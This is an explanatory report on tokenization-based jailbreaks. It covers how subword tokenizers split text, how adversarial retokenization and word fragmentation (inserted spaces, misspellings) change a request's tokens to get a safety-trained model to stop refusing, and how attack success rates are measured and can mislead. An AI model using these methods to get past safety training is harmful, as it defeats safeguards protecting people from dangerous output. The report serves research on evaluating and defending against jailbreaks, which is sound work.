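# How broadly tokenization-based jailbreaks apply across subword language model families

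## How language models split text into tokens, and what a jailbreak is

A language model processes text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary and can be whole words, pieces of words, single characters or single bytes. A separate program, the tokenizer, converts text into tokens before the model receives it. A tokenization-based jailbreak gets a model to answer a harmful request that it would ordinarily refuse. It does this by changing the request's tokens while keeping the wording the same or nearly the same. How widely such attacks apply depends partly on how tokenizers work and how much they differ between developers.

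### Why models use pieces of words

Subword tokenization comes from machine translation. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) addressed a limitation of the translation systems of the time. Their vocabularies held 30,000 to 50,000 words, but languages keep producing new names, compounds and inflections, and a whole-word vocabulary has no entry for a word that was missing from the training text. Sennrich and his colleagues examined 100 rare words in their German data, including 56 compounds and 21 names, and judged that a translator could handle most of the 100 through smaller parts.

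Single characters or bytes would also cover every possible word, but they would make sequences longer. *One Byte, One Token* (2026), which converts a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to raw bytes, reports that the original tokenizer's tokens average 4.35 bytes in English and 3.84 in Chinese, so the same text takes about four times as many tokens when each byte is a token. Subword vocabularies fall in between, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into pieces.

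### Byte-pair encoding on one word

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Sennrich and colleagues adapted from a 1994 compression algorithm, learns a list of merges from a body of text. It starts with single characters, counts each pair of adjacent tokens, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

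Suppose that training produced five merges. The last of them might come from words such as "regard". The word "garden" then goes through these stages:

| Merge, in order | "garden" after the merge |
|---|---|
| (start) | g, a, r, d, e, n |
| e + n | g, a, r, d, en |
| a + r | g, ar, d, en |
| d + en | g, ar, den |
| g + ar | gar, den |
| gar + d | gar, den |

The fifth merge does not apply because the "d" is already part of "den", so BPE outputs [gar, den]. The toy vocabulary has eleven tokens (six letters and five merged pieces).

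### WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by merging, but according to the survey *Between words and characters* (2021), it picks the pair that most improves a simple language model's fit to the training text, while BPE picks the most frequent pair. The difference in how they split new text matters more here. WordPiece ignores the order of merges. As *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) describes it, WordPiece goes from left to right and always takes the longest token that matches. Given the same eleven tokens, it matches "gard" at the start of "garden" and outputs [gard, en]. Real WordPiece vocabularies also mark pieces that continue a word, which this example omits. If no token matches at some point, the formal rule in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020) replaces the entire word with a single "unknown" token, which can happen because of just one unfamiliar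 character.

Unigram, as described in *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018), starts with a vocabulary far larger than needed and repeatedly removes tokens. In each round, it estimates every token's probability and calculates how much worse the vocabulary would fit the training text without that token. It keeps the tokens whose removal would worsen the fit most (80 percent in Kudo's example), along with all single characters, and repeats until the vocabulary is small enough. To split a text, the tokenizer chooses the split whose token probabilities have the highest product. If "gar" has probability 0.01, "den" 0.02, "gard" 0.004 and "en" 0.03, then it chooses [gar, den], which scores 0.0002, over [gard, en], which scores 0.00012. Doubling the probability of "gard" would raise the second score to 0.00024 and reverse the choice. Splits with more tokens usually score lower because more small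 numbers are multiplied together.

Papers often give "SentencePiece" as a tokenizer's type, but *Between words and characters* points out that it is a software package that offers both BPE and Unigram. Readers therefore can't tell from the name alone which method a model uses.

### Bytes underneath, spaces on top

Computers store text as bytes, one for an English letter and several for a Chinese character or an emoji. Byte-level BPE starts merging from the 256 possible bytes instead of from characters, so it can encode any text without an "unknown" token. The vocabulary of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 50,257 tokens, which *Småprat* (2021) breaks down into 256 bytes, 50,000 merged tokens and one end-of-text marker. Far larger vocabularies still include the bytes. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) counts exactly 256 single-byte entries among Qwen3.8's 248,077 tokens.

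Other tokenizers merge characters and use bytes only for characters missing from the vocabulary, a method called byte fallback. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains that these bytes are never merged, so no token can span a character encoded this way. A rare symbol in the middle of a word therefore splits the word in two.

Spaces do the same in nearly every tokenizer. Before merging starts, a step called pre-tokenization cuts the text into chunks. Merges cannot join text from different chunks, so no token can span two of them (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025, *SuperBPE*). Most current open models make these cuts with a pattern-matching rule. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3.2, gpt-oss, Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Mistral 3 and Qwen3 among them. Such rules may also split numbers; Qwen3.8, for example, gives every digit its own token.

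In the toy example, a stray space turns "garden" into "g arden". The chunks are now "g" and "arden", which become [g] and [ar, den], ignoring the space. The token "gar" can no longer form, although the letters and their order are unchanged. Li, Wu and Liu (2026) use inserted spaces as an experimental probe for this reason in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*.

Splitting text at spaces is a convention that a developer could drop. Liu and colleagues split at spaces in the first stage of vocabulary training but not in the second, so common phrases such as "by the way" can become single tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000, their tokenizer encodes text in up to 33 percent fewer tokens than ordinary BPE.

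### One text, many tokenizations

A tokenizer normally outputs one fixed sequence of tokens for a given text, called its canonical tokenization. The vocabulary nearly always allows other sequences that spell the same text, called noncanonical tokenizations. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3 splits as [p, enguin] although its vocabulary also allows [peng, uin]. The tokenizer's merge rules determine the canonical tokenization, which need not split a word into meaningful parts, as "enguin" shows.

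We can count all the ways to spell "garden" with tokens recursively. Let N(i) be the number of ways to spell the first i letters, with N(0) = 1. Every such spelling ends in some token, so we get N(i) by taking each possible last token, counting the ways to spell the letters before it, and adding up these counts.

| Letters so far | Tokens that can come last | Ways to spell them |
|---|---|---|
| g | g | 1 |
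| ga | a | 1 |
| gar | r, ar, gar | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| gard | d, gard | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| garde | e | 4 |
| garden | n, en, den | 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 |

These eleven tokens therefore allow eleven tokenizations, one of them canonical, though the matching numbers are a coincidence. The maximum for a six-letter word is 2^5, or 32, because each of the five gaps between letters may or may not be a token boundary. Each additional letter doubles that maximum. Real vocabularies allow far fewer tokenizations, but the number still grows exponentially with the length of the text. A full sentence has too many to list, so researchers store them as a graph in which every path from start to end is one tokenization. *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization* (2024) draws random tokenizations from such a graph, and Geh and colleagues use a related one in their attack.

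All eleven look identical to a person, since joining the pieces always gives back "garden". The model receives only the number of each token in the vocabulary, not the letters. Kudo lists five tokenizations of "Hello World" under one vocabulary. One reaches the model as 13586, 137, 255 and another as 320, 7363, 255. The model has to process the second sequence without the tokens it would normally get for that greeting.

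### The tokenizers of current model families

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a design and usually a tokenizer. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, with 100,000 from OpenAI's tiktoken library and 28,000 added for languages other than English. The OLMo 2 report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), says OLMo 2 uses the pre-tokenizer and vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the gpt-oss tokenizer as an extension of the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. The figures below for other families, and for the exact size of OLMo 2's vocabulary, come from outside papers that worked with the tokenizers, including *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025).

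| Model | Method | Vocabulary size | Where the size comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Byte-level BPE | 128,000 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Llama 4 | BPE | 200,000 | *Incremental BPE Tokenization* |
| Gemma 3 | BPE | 262,144 | *Incremental BPE Tokenization* |
| Qwen 2.5 | Byte-level BPE | 151,665 | *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction* |
| Qwen3.8 | Byte-level BPE | 248,077 | *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* |
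| Mistral 3 | BPE | 131,072 | *Incremental BPE Tokenization* |
| OLMo 2 | Byte-level BPE | 100,278 | *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction* |
| gpt-oss | BPE | 201,088 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | BPE | 128,000 | *Incremental BPE Tokenization* |

Published vocabulary sizes for the same model can differ. For gpt-oss, OpenAI gives 201,088 tokens, *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives 200,019, and *Incremental BPE Tokenization* gives 199,998. The counts probably differ because some include the special tokens that mark the turns of a chat and others leave them out.

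Every model in the table uses BPE, so comparing these families cannot show how WordPiece or Unigram models would fare. The families are also not independent. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that Llama 3 and OLMo 2 both build on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so an attack that works on both is weaker evidence of broad applicability than it would be if their vocabularies were unrelated. Within a family, the tokenizer can change considerably between generations. Mistral Large 2 had a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens according to Park and colleagues, a quarter of the figure for Mistral 3. Tokenizer labels in the literature also need checking. Li and colleagues list Llama 3.1 under SentencePiece, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's account of a vocabulary built on tiktoken.

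Developers of closed models, whose weights are not public, vary in how much of their tokenizers they release. OpenAI publishes tokenizers in tiktoken. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* compares tokenizers from several developers, and the one it uses for Anthropic is from Claude 2.1, a model several generations old. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) also compares tokenizers. It cites public tokenizer code for OpenAI and Mistral, but only product documentation for Google and a software development kit for xAI. Such documentation and kits can give customers a token count without the full vocabulary. This suggests that Anthropic, Google and xAI do not publish complete tokenizers for their current flagship models, but the evidence is indirect and the conclusion may not hold for all three.

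### How models come to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

In pre-training, the long first phase, a model learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers then train the model further on far fewer examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward step. When the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal, the model learns to refuse.

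Li and colleagues measured how much of the tendency to refuse comes from this second phase. They took 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models, and compared each model's score for a refusing first word such as "Sorry" with its score for a complying one such as "Sure". Before safety training, the refusing word led by 1.6 points in Qwen-2.5-7B, 1.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.6 in Mistral-7B. In the finished chat models, the leads were 13.6, 15.7 and 9.0. Most of the lead therefore appeared after pre-training in all three models, though three is a small sample and the test measured only the first word of each answer.

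Geh and colleagues suggest that pre-training is large enough for a model to learn what a text means in many of its tokenizations, while the much smaller safety phase teaches it to refuse mainly when the text is in its canonical tokenization. A model could then understand a request in unusual tokens without refusing it. The experiments on defenses cast some doubt on this hypothesis.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The answer has to address the request, so nonsense does not count even if the model did not refuse. Counting it as a success makes an attack look stronger than it is.

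### Two routes through the tokenizer

Adversarial tokenization changes how a request is split into tokens without changing its text. If a tokenizer normally splits "garden" into [gar, den], the attacker might use [gard, en] instead. The attacker searches these noncanonical tokenizations for one that the model answers. Some differ from the canonical sequence at a single boundary and others almost everywhere, which affects both how well the model follows the text and how readily it refuses. The attacker must also be able to submit token IDs directly, because a service that accepts only text would run its own tokenizer and produce [gar, den] again.

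In word fragmentation, the attacker inserts a space, swaps a letter or alters capitals so that the ordinary tokenizer splits a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, while a person can still read it. The edit can also change how unaltered letters are grouped. If "garden" is misspelled as "gardan", the toy merges give [gard, a, n]. Because "den" can no longer form, the fifth merge, which did not apply before, now joins "gar" and "d", and the token "gar" disappears although none of its letters changed. Each resulting sequence is canonical for the misspelled text, and anyone who can type into a chat window can send it.

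Adversarial tokenization and word fragmentation both differ from a better-known family of attacks that search for extra tokens to attach to a request. The standard example is GCG, which uses the model's gradients (the signals that show how a small change in the input would shift the output) to find a suffix that makes the model more likely to comply. The suffix often reads as gibberish, and the original request stays unchanged. Geh and colleagues distinguish GCG, which adds to the text, from adversarial tokenization, which changes only how the text is represented in tokens. Word fragmentation alters the text within the words of the request itself. An attacker can also combine the methods, for instance by retokenizing a request and then adding a GCG suffix, and a success in such a test can't be attributed to either method alone.

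## How attack success is scored

Papers on jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests, or of responses, that count as successful attacks. The ASR depends heavily on the rule for counting successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models and scored the results in several ways. For an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, the average ASR was 96.0 percent under one rule and 2.7 percent under another. The ASR also depends on which requests are used, how many tries each one gets and which requests are left out of the count.

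### The sets of harmful requests

Geh and colleagues tested adversarial tokenization on three public sets of requests, all mainly in English. AdvBench has 520 requests and comes from the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues that introduced GCG. Malicious, short for MaliciousInstruct, has 100 and comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues on how sampling settings affect safety. MasterKey has 45 and comes from work by Yi Liu and colleagues on jailbreaking ChatGPT. Li and colleagues used HarmBench, released in 2024 by Mazeika and colleagues, running their main attack tests on 200 of its requests and many of their first-word score measurements on 50.

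AdvBench contains duplicates and near-duplicates, so it covers fewer topics than its size suggests, and an attack that works on a common topic gets credit for it repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used a subset of 50 requests that earlier researchers had selected to avoid this repetition.

Some "harmful" requests in such collections are not harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined another set, which has 160 requests, and found that one is only for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the set's ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Answering an allowed request raises the ASR even though it is not a safety failure.

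One way to check for this problem is to score the responses to the requests without any attack. The table gives the average scores that Geh and colleagues found on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 (refused or useless) to 1 (a full answer).

| Request set | Requests | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | .023 | .020 | .015 |
| Malicious | 100 | .176 | .042 | .036 |
| MasterKey | 45 | .272 | .219 | .231 |

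Without an attack, all three models score more than ten times higher on MasterKey than on AdvBench. The averages don't show whether the models' safety training covers the MasterKey requests poorly or some of these requests are not clearly harmful. Either way, an attack's score on MasterKey means little until one subtracts the score without an attack. A single request also makes up 2.2 percent of MasterKey because the set is so small. Li and colleagues measured attacks only on HarmBench, so their figures may not carry over to other requests.

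### Refusal keywords

The simplest measure searches a response for phrases such as "sorry" or "cannot" and counts a success if it finds none. It takes little computation, but it only detects the absence of the listed phrases. The translation attack scored 96.0 percent on this measure. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final responses from one model, Vicuna, they found that 31 simply translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping.

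Keyword lists can also misclassify compliance as refusal. Geh and colleagues used a list that includes "legal" and "ethical" in a separate test, where an attacker appends an instruction to a harmless user's message. A response that complied but contained either word would count as a refusal.

Confused answers are a particular problem when scoring tokenization attacks, because unusual tokens can make a request hard to follow. In an example from Li and colleagues, Qwen-3-4B responded to a fragmented request by calling it unclear and suggesting that it contained a typo. A keyword check could easily count this as a successful attack. Li and colleagues also compared edits to safety-related words with edits to neutral words. Editing the safety-related words worked better on all six models when scored by keywords but on only four when scored by a judge model, so the choice of measure can affect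 how broadly an attack appears to apply.

### The logit gap

Before a language model produces a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. Higher logits mean higher probabilities. The logit gap is the lead of refusing over complying first tokens, which Li and colleagues used to compare models before and after safety training:

Gap = (highest logit among refusing tokens) − (highest logit among complying tokens)

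The refusing tokens are "I", "Sorry", "As", "No", "Unfortunately" and "cannot", and the complying tokens are "Sure", "Okay", "Here" and "Step". A positive gap means the model favors a refusing start. Since a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, a gap of g makes the top refusing token e^g times as probable as the top complying one. For example, if the top refusing token is "Sorry" with a logit of 14 and the top complying token is "Sure" with a logit of 12, the gap is 2 and "Sorry" is about 7.4 times as probable. The average gap of 13.6 in the finished Qwen-2.5-7B corresponds to a factor of about 800,000.

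Researchers can compute the gap without generating text, so they can measure the effect of every possible one-letter edit to a request. However, the word lists are crude. For example, they count "I" as refusing, even though a model can also start with "I can help".

Li and colleagues tested how well the gap predicts actual refusals, using 100 HarmBench requests on each of four models. They report the result as ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen refused request has a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

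| Model | Refused | Answered | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88 | 12 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 74 | 26 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 52 | 48 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79 | 21 | 0.66 |
| All four | 293 | 107 | 0.84 |

Across the four models, the refusal rate rose from 0 percent for requests with a negative gap to 94 percent for those with a gap above 20. The gap predicted refusal well on Llama-3.1 but weakly on Qwen-2.5. Li and colleagues attribute the weak result partly to how few requests Qwen-2.5 answered, but this can't be the main reason, since Llama-3.1 answered even fewer and had the best result. The Llama-3.1 result is based on only 12 answered requests. The check did not include Gemma-3-4B, the fifth model in their main gap experiment.

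A negative gap also does not mean that the model gives a harmful answer. Li and colleagues had another model judge 167 responses to requests in which inserted spaces had turned the gap negative. It labeled 30 harmful, 50 partly harmful and 87 not harmful. Their headline figure of 48 percent includes the partly harmful responses; without them, it would be 18 percent. The low rate makes sense because the attack chose each space to reduce the gap as much as possible, which can change the gap more than it changes the model's behavior.

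### A judge model's rating

A judge is a language model that reads a request and its response and decides how harmful the response is. Geh and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to rate each response from 1 to 5, using a rubric from earlier work. They report the average rating and the attack success rate (ASR), which here means the share of responses rated 5, or extremely harmful.

One attack can have a higher average rating than another but a lower ASR. If an attack gets one response rated 5 and four rated 1, its average is 1.8 and its ASR is 20 percent. If another gets five responses rated 3, its average is 3 and its ASR is zero.

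Geh and colleagues describe this attack success rate (ASR) as a percentage of prompts, but their numbers only fit a percentage of responses. They generated 32 responses per request, or 1,440 for the 45 requests in MasterKey. The ASR on Llama 3 without an attack is 9.72 percent, which is 140 of 1,440 responses. No whole number of the 45 requests gives that percentage.

Li and colleagues used a coarser scale. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge to label each response "yes", "partial" or "no" for whether it provided harmful information that fulfilled the request. Their "strict" ASR counts only "yes", and their "loose" ASR, which they use for most comparisons, also counts "partial".

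### StrongREJECT

Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT in 2024 to deal with responses that avoid refusing but are useless. A judge decides whether the response refuses (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. Nguyen and colleagues give the published formula as:

Score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0 whatever its other ratings. A non-refusal rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or 0.625. A non-refusal rated 1 for both also scores 0, so a response that merely translates the request back into English scores 0 if the judge rates it correctly.

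This makes StrongREJECT the strongest of the four measures, but it rates whether an answer is convincing, and a detailed, confident answer can be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues note that such scores do not measure how much a response would help someone cause harm. An average score is also not a success rate, because an average of .25 could mean that a quarter of the responses were complete answers or that every response was a poor one. To get a rate, Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above .5 as successes.

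They also replaced the original judge with Qwen3-30B, so the original judge's accuracy checks do not apply to their version. In one experiment, Qwen3-30B found successes for 50 percent of requests, fairly close to the figure of about 42 percent from an informal reading by hand.

Stronger measures do not always give lower numbers. Nguyen and colleagues also used an existing classifier trained on human preferences between responses. For DeepInception, an attack that wraps requests in nested fiction, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while the StrongREJECT criteria gave 56. For the translation attack, the classifier found 94 successes and the StrongREJECT criteria gave 4. A fixed discount would therefore not convert one measure into another.

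### When the measure reverses a result

Geh and colleagues scored the same attacks with StrongREJECT and with GPT-4o-mini, and the two sometimes give different results on whether an attack had any effect. The table shows two cases on Llama 3. The FFA attack places the request in a fixed template with a fictional or professional setting.

| Requests and attack | StrongREJECT | Average rating (1 to 5) | ASR |
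|---|---|---|---|
| MasterKey, no attack | .272 | 2.356 | 9.72% |
| MasterKey, GCG | .258 | 2.588 | 12.78% |
| Malicious, no attack | .176 | 1.838 | 5.12% |
| Malicious, FFA | .159 | 1.998 | 7.16% |

GCG made Llama 3 slightly less compliant on MasterKey as measured by StrongREJECT, but the ASR's count of extremely harmful responses rose from 140 to 184. The StrongREJECT averages differ by only .014 and each has a standard error of about .007, so the difference could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that StrongREJECT showed no effect while the ASR showed an increase. The FFA reversal is clearer, at about two and a half standard errors.

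The published standard errors seem to treat all 32 responses to a request as independent. Responses to the same request tend to be similar, and there are only 45 or 100 requests, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The ASR's strict cutoff does not fully explain the reversals, because the average rating also rose in both cases. The two judges must have scored some responses differently. A suffix or a fictional setting may lead the model to write something that looks harmful but does not answer the request well. Such a response could score high on a harmfulness rubric but not on StrongREJECT.

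### Repeated tries

An ASR can count responses or requests. When it counts requests, a common rule is best-of-N: the attacker tries N random variants of a request, and the request counts as a success if any one of them works. If every try has the same chance p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If an attack has a 1 percent chance of success per try, the chance that at least one of 200 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. The increase comes entirely from the number of tries, since the chance of success on each try stays the same.

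Real tries are not independent. Variants of one request share most of their wording and go to the same model, so if the model refuses one, it will probably refuse similar ones. Some attacks also choose each new try based on the previous result, which can raise the chance of success on later tries.

Requests also differ in difficulty. For random tries with a given average chance of success, these differences always lower the best-of-N result, because more tries on an easy request add nothing once one has succeeded. Suppose 100 requests have an average chance of 1 percent per try. If each has exactly that chance, 200 tries per request succeed on about 87 of them. If ten requests have a 10 percent chance and the other 90 have none, 200 tries per request succeed on only about ten.

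Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect of this spread in Llama 2. As they made its sampling more random, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20 percent except at the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose. Some requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries. Neither a single-try rate nor a best-of-N rate can therefore be calculated from the other alone.

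Attack success rates aren't directly comparable when one attack gets more tries than another. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89 percent for their sampling method and 31 percent for GCG on the same Llama 2 model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the sampling method got 392 responses per request, compared with one for GCG. With 392 independent tries, an attack that has a 1 percent chance of success per try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

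Repeating a request can work well without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unchanged requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each and succeeded at least once on 83 percent of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier evaluation had reached 88 percent with about as many tries, though with a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues, using default settings, found that Llama 2 gave no successful answers to 50 unchanged requests when asked each one once, but by the StrongREJECT criteria it answered half of them at least once in 100 tries.

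A best-of-N attack should have to succeed more often than repeating the unchanged request the same number of times. The word-fragmentation tests by Li and colleagues largely avoid the problem of lucky sampling. The model always picked its highest-scoring next token, so an unchanged request would get essentially the same response every time, and any success after the first try must come from the edits.

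More tries also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 0.5 percent of harmless responses as successful attacks and checks 200 independent harmless responses per request, it will report at least one false success for about 63 percent of requests.

These counting rules make the two main studies of tokenization attacks hard to compare. Geh and colleagues define ASR as the share of individual responses that receive the highest harm rating. Li and colleagues define their main ASR as the share of requests for which an attack with up to 200 variants produced at least a partly harmful response. A 20 percent rate in the first study could therefore reflect a stronger attack than a 40 percent rate in the second. It is safer to compare model families within one study than across the two.

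### Requests the model never refused

A model sometimes answers a harmful request without any attack, and researchers have to decide whether to count it. Li and colleagues show how much this matters with SmoothLLM, a defense that collects answers to several randomly altered copies of a request and goes by the majority. On Mistral-7B, they started with 200 requests, of which the model refused 104 before any attack. With the defense in place, the attack succeeded on 21 of those 104:

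21 / 104 = 20.2 percent

The SmoothLLM paper counts this way, because the defense only acts when the model would have refused. Adding the 96 requests that Mistral never refused gives:

(21 + 96) / 200 = 117 / 200 = 58.5 percent

The first rate measures how often the attack gets past a refusal, and the second measures how often a user gets an answer, whether or not the attack contributed. Li and colleagues prefer the second for comparing defenses. For most of the model families they tested, whether SmoothLLM looks better or worse than retraining the model depends on which rate is used.

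The 58.5 percent figure probably overstates harm because it counts all 96 unrefused requests as harmful successes. In the same study, the attack on undefended Mistral had an ASR of 35.0 percent, or 70 of 200 requests, when a judge had to find at least partial harm. If all 96 plain answers had been harmful, the attack should have succeeded on at least about that many requests. Gemma-3-4B and both Qwen models also had more unrefused requests than judged successes. Some of the unrefused answers were probably harmless, so this count has some of the same weakness as keyword matching.

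Li and colleagues leave some requests out of the gap experiments for a similar reason. They report how often inserted spaces turned a positive gap negative, so they exclude requests whose gap was not positive before the spaces were inserted. This removed nine of the 50 requests for Gemma-3-4B.

### How reliable the judges are

Li and colleagues checked their main judge against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three labeled the same 200 responses from Llama-3.1-8B, 50 from each of four conditions: the ordinary model, a version retrained with DPO, a version retrained on example refusals (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and the ordinary model behind the Llama Guard safety filter.

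| Condition | Gemini Flash | Flash-Lite | Claude | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 34% | 48% | 36% | 32% |
| DPO | 24% | 42% | 32% | 36% |
| Llama Guard | 8% | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| SFT | 6% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

The ASR for the DPO version ranged from 24 to 42 percent for the same responses, depending on the judge. The ranking of the four conditions also varied between judges, although Li and colleagues write that it was identical under all of them. SFT had more successes than Llama Guard when Claude was the judge, but fewer with either of the two Gemini models. The majority vote also puts DPO above the ordinary model, although each judge individually put it below. These differences amount to only a few responses, since each response is worth two points. The large difference between the first two conditions and the last two holds under every judge. Li and colleagues advise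 against relying on differences under 10 points.

Pairs of judges gave the same label to between 75 and 81 percent of responses. Some of this agreement would happen by chance because most responses were not harmful. If the two Gemini models had labeled responses as successes at random, at their average rates of 18 and 29 percent, they would have agreed on success or failure about 63 percent of the time. Two of the three judges also come from the same developer and could make the same mistakes. No human labeled the responses, so this comparison can't measure the judges' accuracy.

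The main judge also received incomplete text, because Li and colleagues cut each request to 150 characters and each response to 300. At the typical English rate of roughly four characters per token, 300 characters is about 75 tokens, while the model could write up to 512. The judge could therefore miss harmful instructions that follow an opening warning, or mark a response as harmful because it opens helpfully, even if the rest says nothing useful. It is unclear which error is more common.

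The check covered only Llama-3.1-8B, which matters for comparing families. Chouldechova and colleagues show why with a formula for the ASR that a judge will report on average, where α is the true success rate:

Expected ASR = (true positive rate) × α + (false positive rate) × (1 − α)

A judge's true positive rate is the share of successful attacks that it labels as successes, and its false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models. On the first, the judge's true positive rate is 90 percent and its false positive rate is 30 percent, so the measured success rate is 60 percent. On the second, the rates are 76 and 16 percent, so the measured success rate is 46 percent. The judge labels 80 percent of responses correctly on both models, but the first looks much more vulnerable.

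Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which judges often mistook a safe kind of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. They also warn that attacks using strange text may produce more confused answers and therefore more false positives. Noncanonical tokens and broken-up words could well have the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues propose measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

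### From success rates to severity

Even a perfectly measured ASR only describes how often an attack works. It does not distinguish a jailbreak that reveals something anyone could look up from one that gives an attacker a new ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a framework for rating that difference. As Kumari, in *Explained*, a Business Standard article of November 2026, describes it, the framework considers four factors:

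- which restricted capability the jailbreak unlocks
- how broad or powerful that capability is
- how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice
- how easily others can find and reproduce it

The framework covers only jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, and the Forum is taking comments on this first version until December 21, 2026. None of the four factors is a success rate, so a high ASR on AdvBench would not by itself make a jailbreak severe. The two kinds of tokenization attack would probably score differently on the factor for practical use, since only word fragmentation works through an ordinary chat window.

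## The same text in different tokens

Adversarial tokenization changes the token boundaries in a request but not its characters. Geh and colleagues tested whether models still understand text tokenized in unusual ways, and whether they still refuse harmful requests tokenized that way. Both tests required measuring how far a token sequence departs from the canonical one.

### Tokenization distance

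A boundary is a position where one token ends and the next begins. The tokenization distance from the canonical sequence c to another sequence u is the number of boundaries in u that are absent from c. Writing E(u) for the set of boundaries in u:

Distance = |E(u) \ E(c)|

The formula counts the boundaries in u that are not in c. In the toy vocabulary from earlier, the canonical tokenization of "garden" is [gar, den], whose only boundary comes after the third letter.

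| Tokenization | Boundaries after letter | New boundaries | New tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gar, den | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| gard, en | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| g, ar, den | 1, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| g, ar, d, en | 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 4 |
| g, a, r, d, e, n | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 6 |

Removed boundaries don't add to the distance. The sequence [gard, en] loses the boundary after "r" and gains one after "d", so its distance from [gar, den] is 1. The measure therefore depends on direction. Going from [gar, den] to single letters is a distance of 4, but going back is a distance of 0. Geh and colleagues don't count removals because they know of no efficient way to sample evenly at a fixed distance when removals count too, and they suspect that none exists.

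Geh and colleagues also use a slightly different count. The boundary formula appears in an appendix, but their sampling method counts tokens that are absent from the canonical sequence, and they describe distance that way in a talk on the paper. The last column of the table gives this token count. With Llama 3's tokenizer, [peng, uin] is 1 boundary or 2 tokens away from [p, enguin]. The distances in their experiments are probably token counts, since that method produced the samples. Both counts are zero for the canonical sequence and highest for single characters, so the choice should not change the overall trends.

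### Sampling at a chosen distance

Most tokenizations of a text are a moderate distance from the canonical one. Of the eleven ways to tokenize "garden", one has no new boundaries, three have one, four have two, two have three and one has four. In longer texts, very small and very large distances are much rarer, so a random draw from all tokenizations would almost never be close to the canonical sequence. Measuring how a model's behavior changes with distance therefore requires sampling at each distance separately.

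Geh and colleagues do this with a decision diagram, the graph mentioned earlier in which each path is one tokenization. The diagram for "garden" has seven points, one before the first letter and one after each letter. Each token that matches part of the word becomes an arrow from the point where it starts to the point where it ends, so "gar" runs from point 0 to point 3 and "den" from point 3 to point 6. Eleven arrows cover all eleven tokenizations. The diagram stays small because paths share arrows. For example, [gar], [g, ar] and [g, a, r] all arrive at point 3, so they share the same arrows for the rest of the word.

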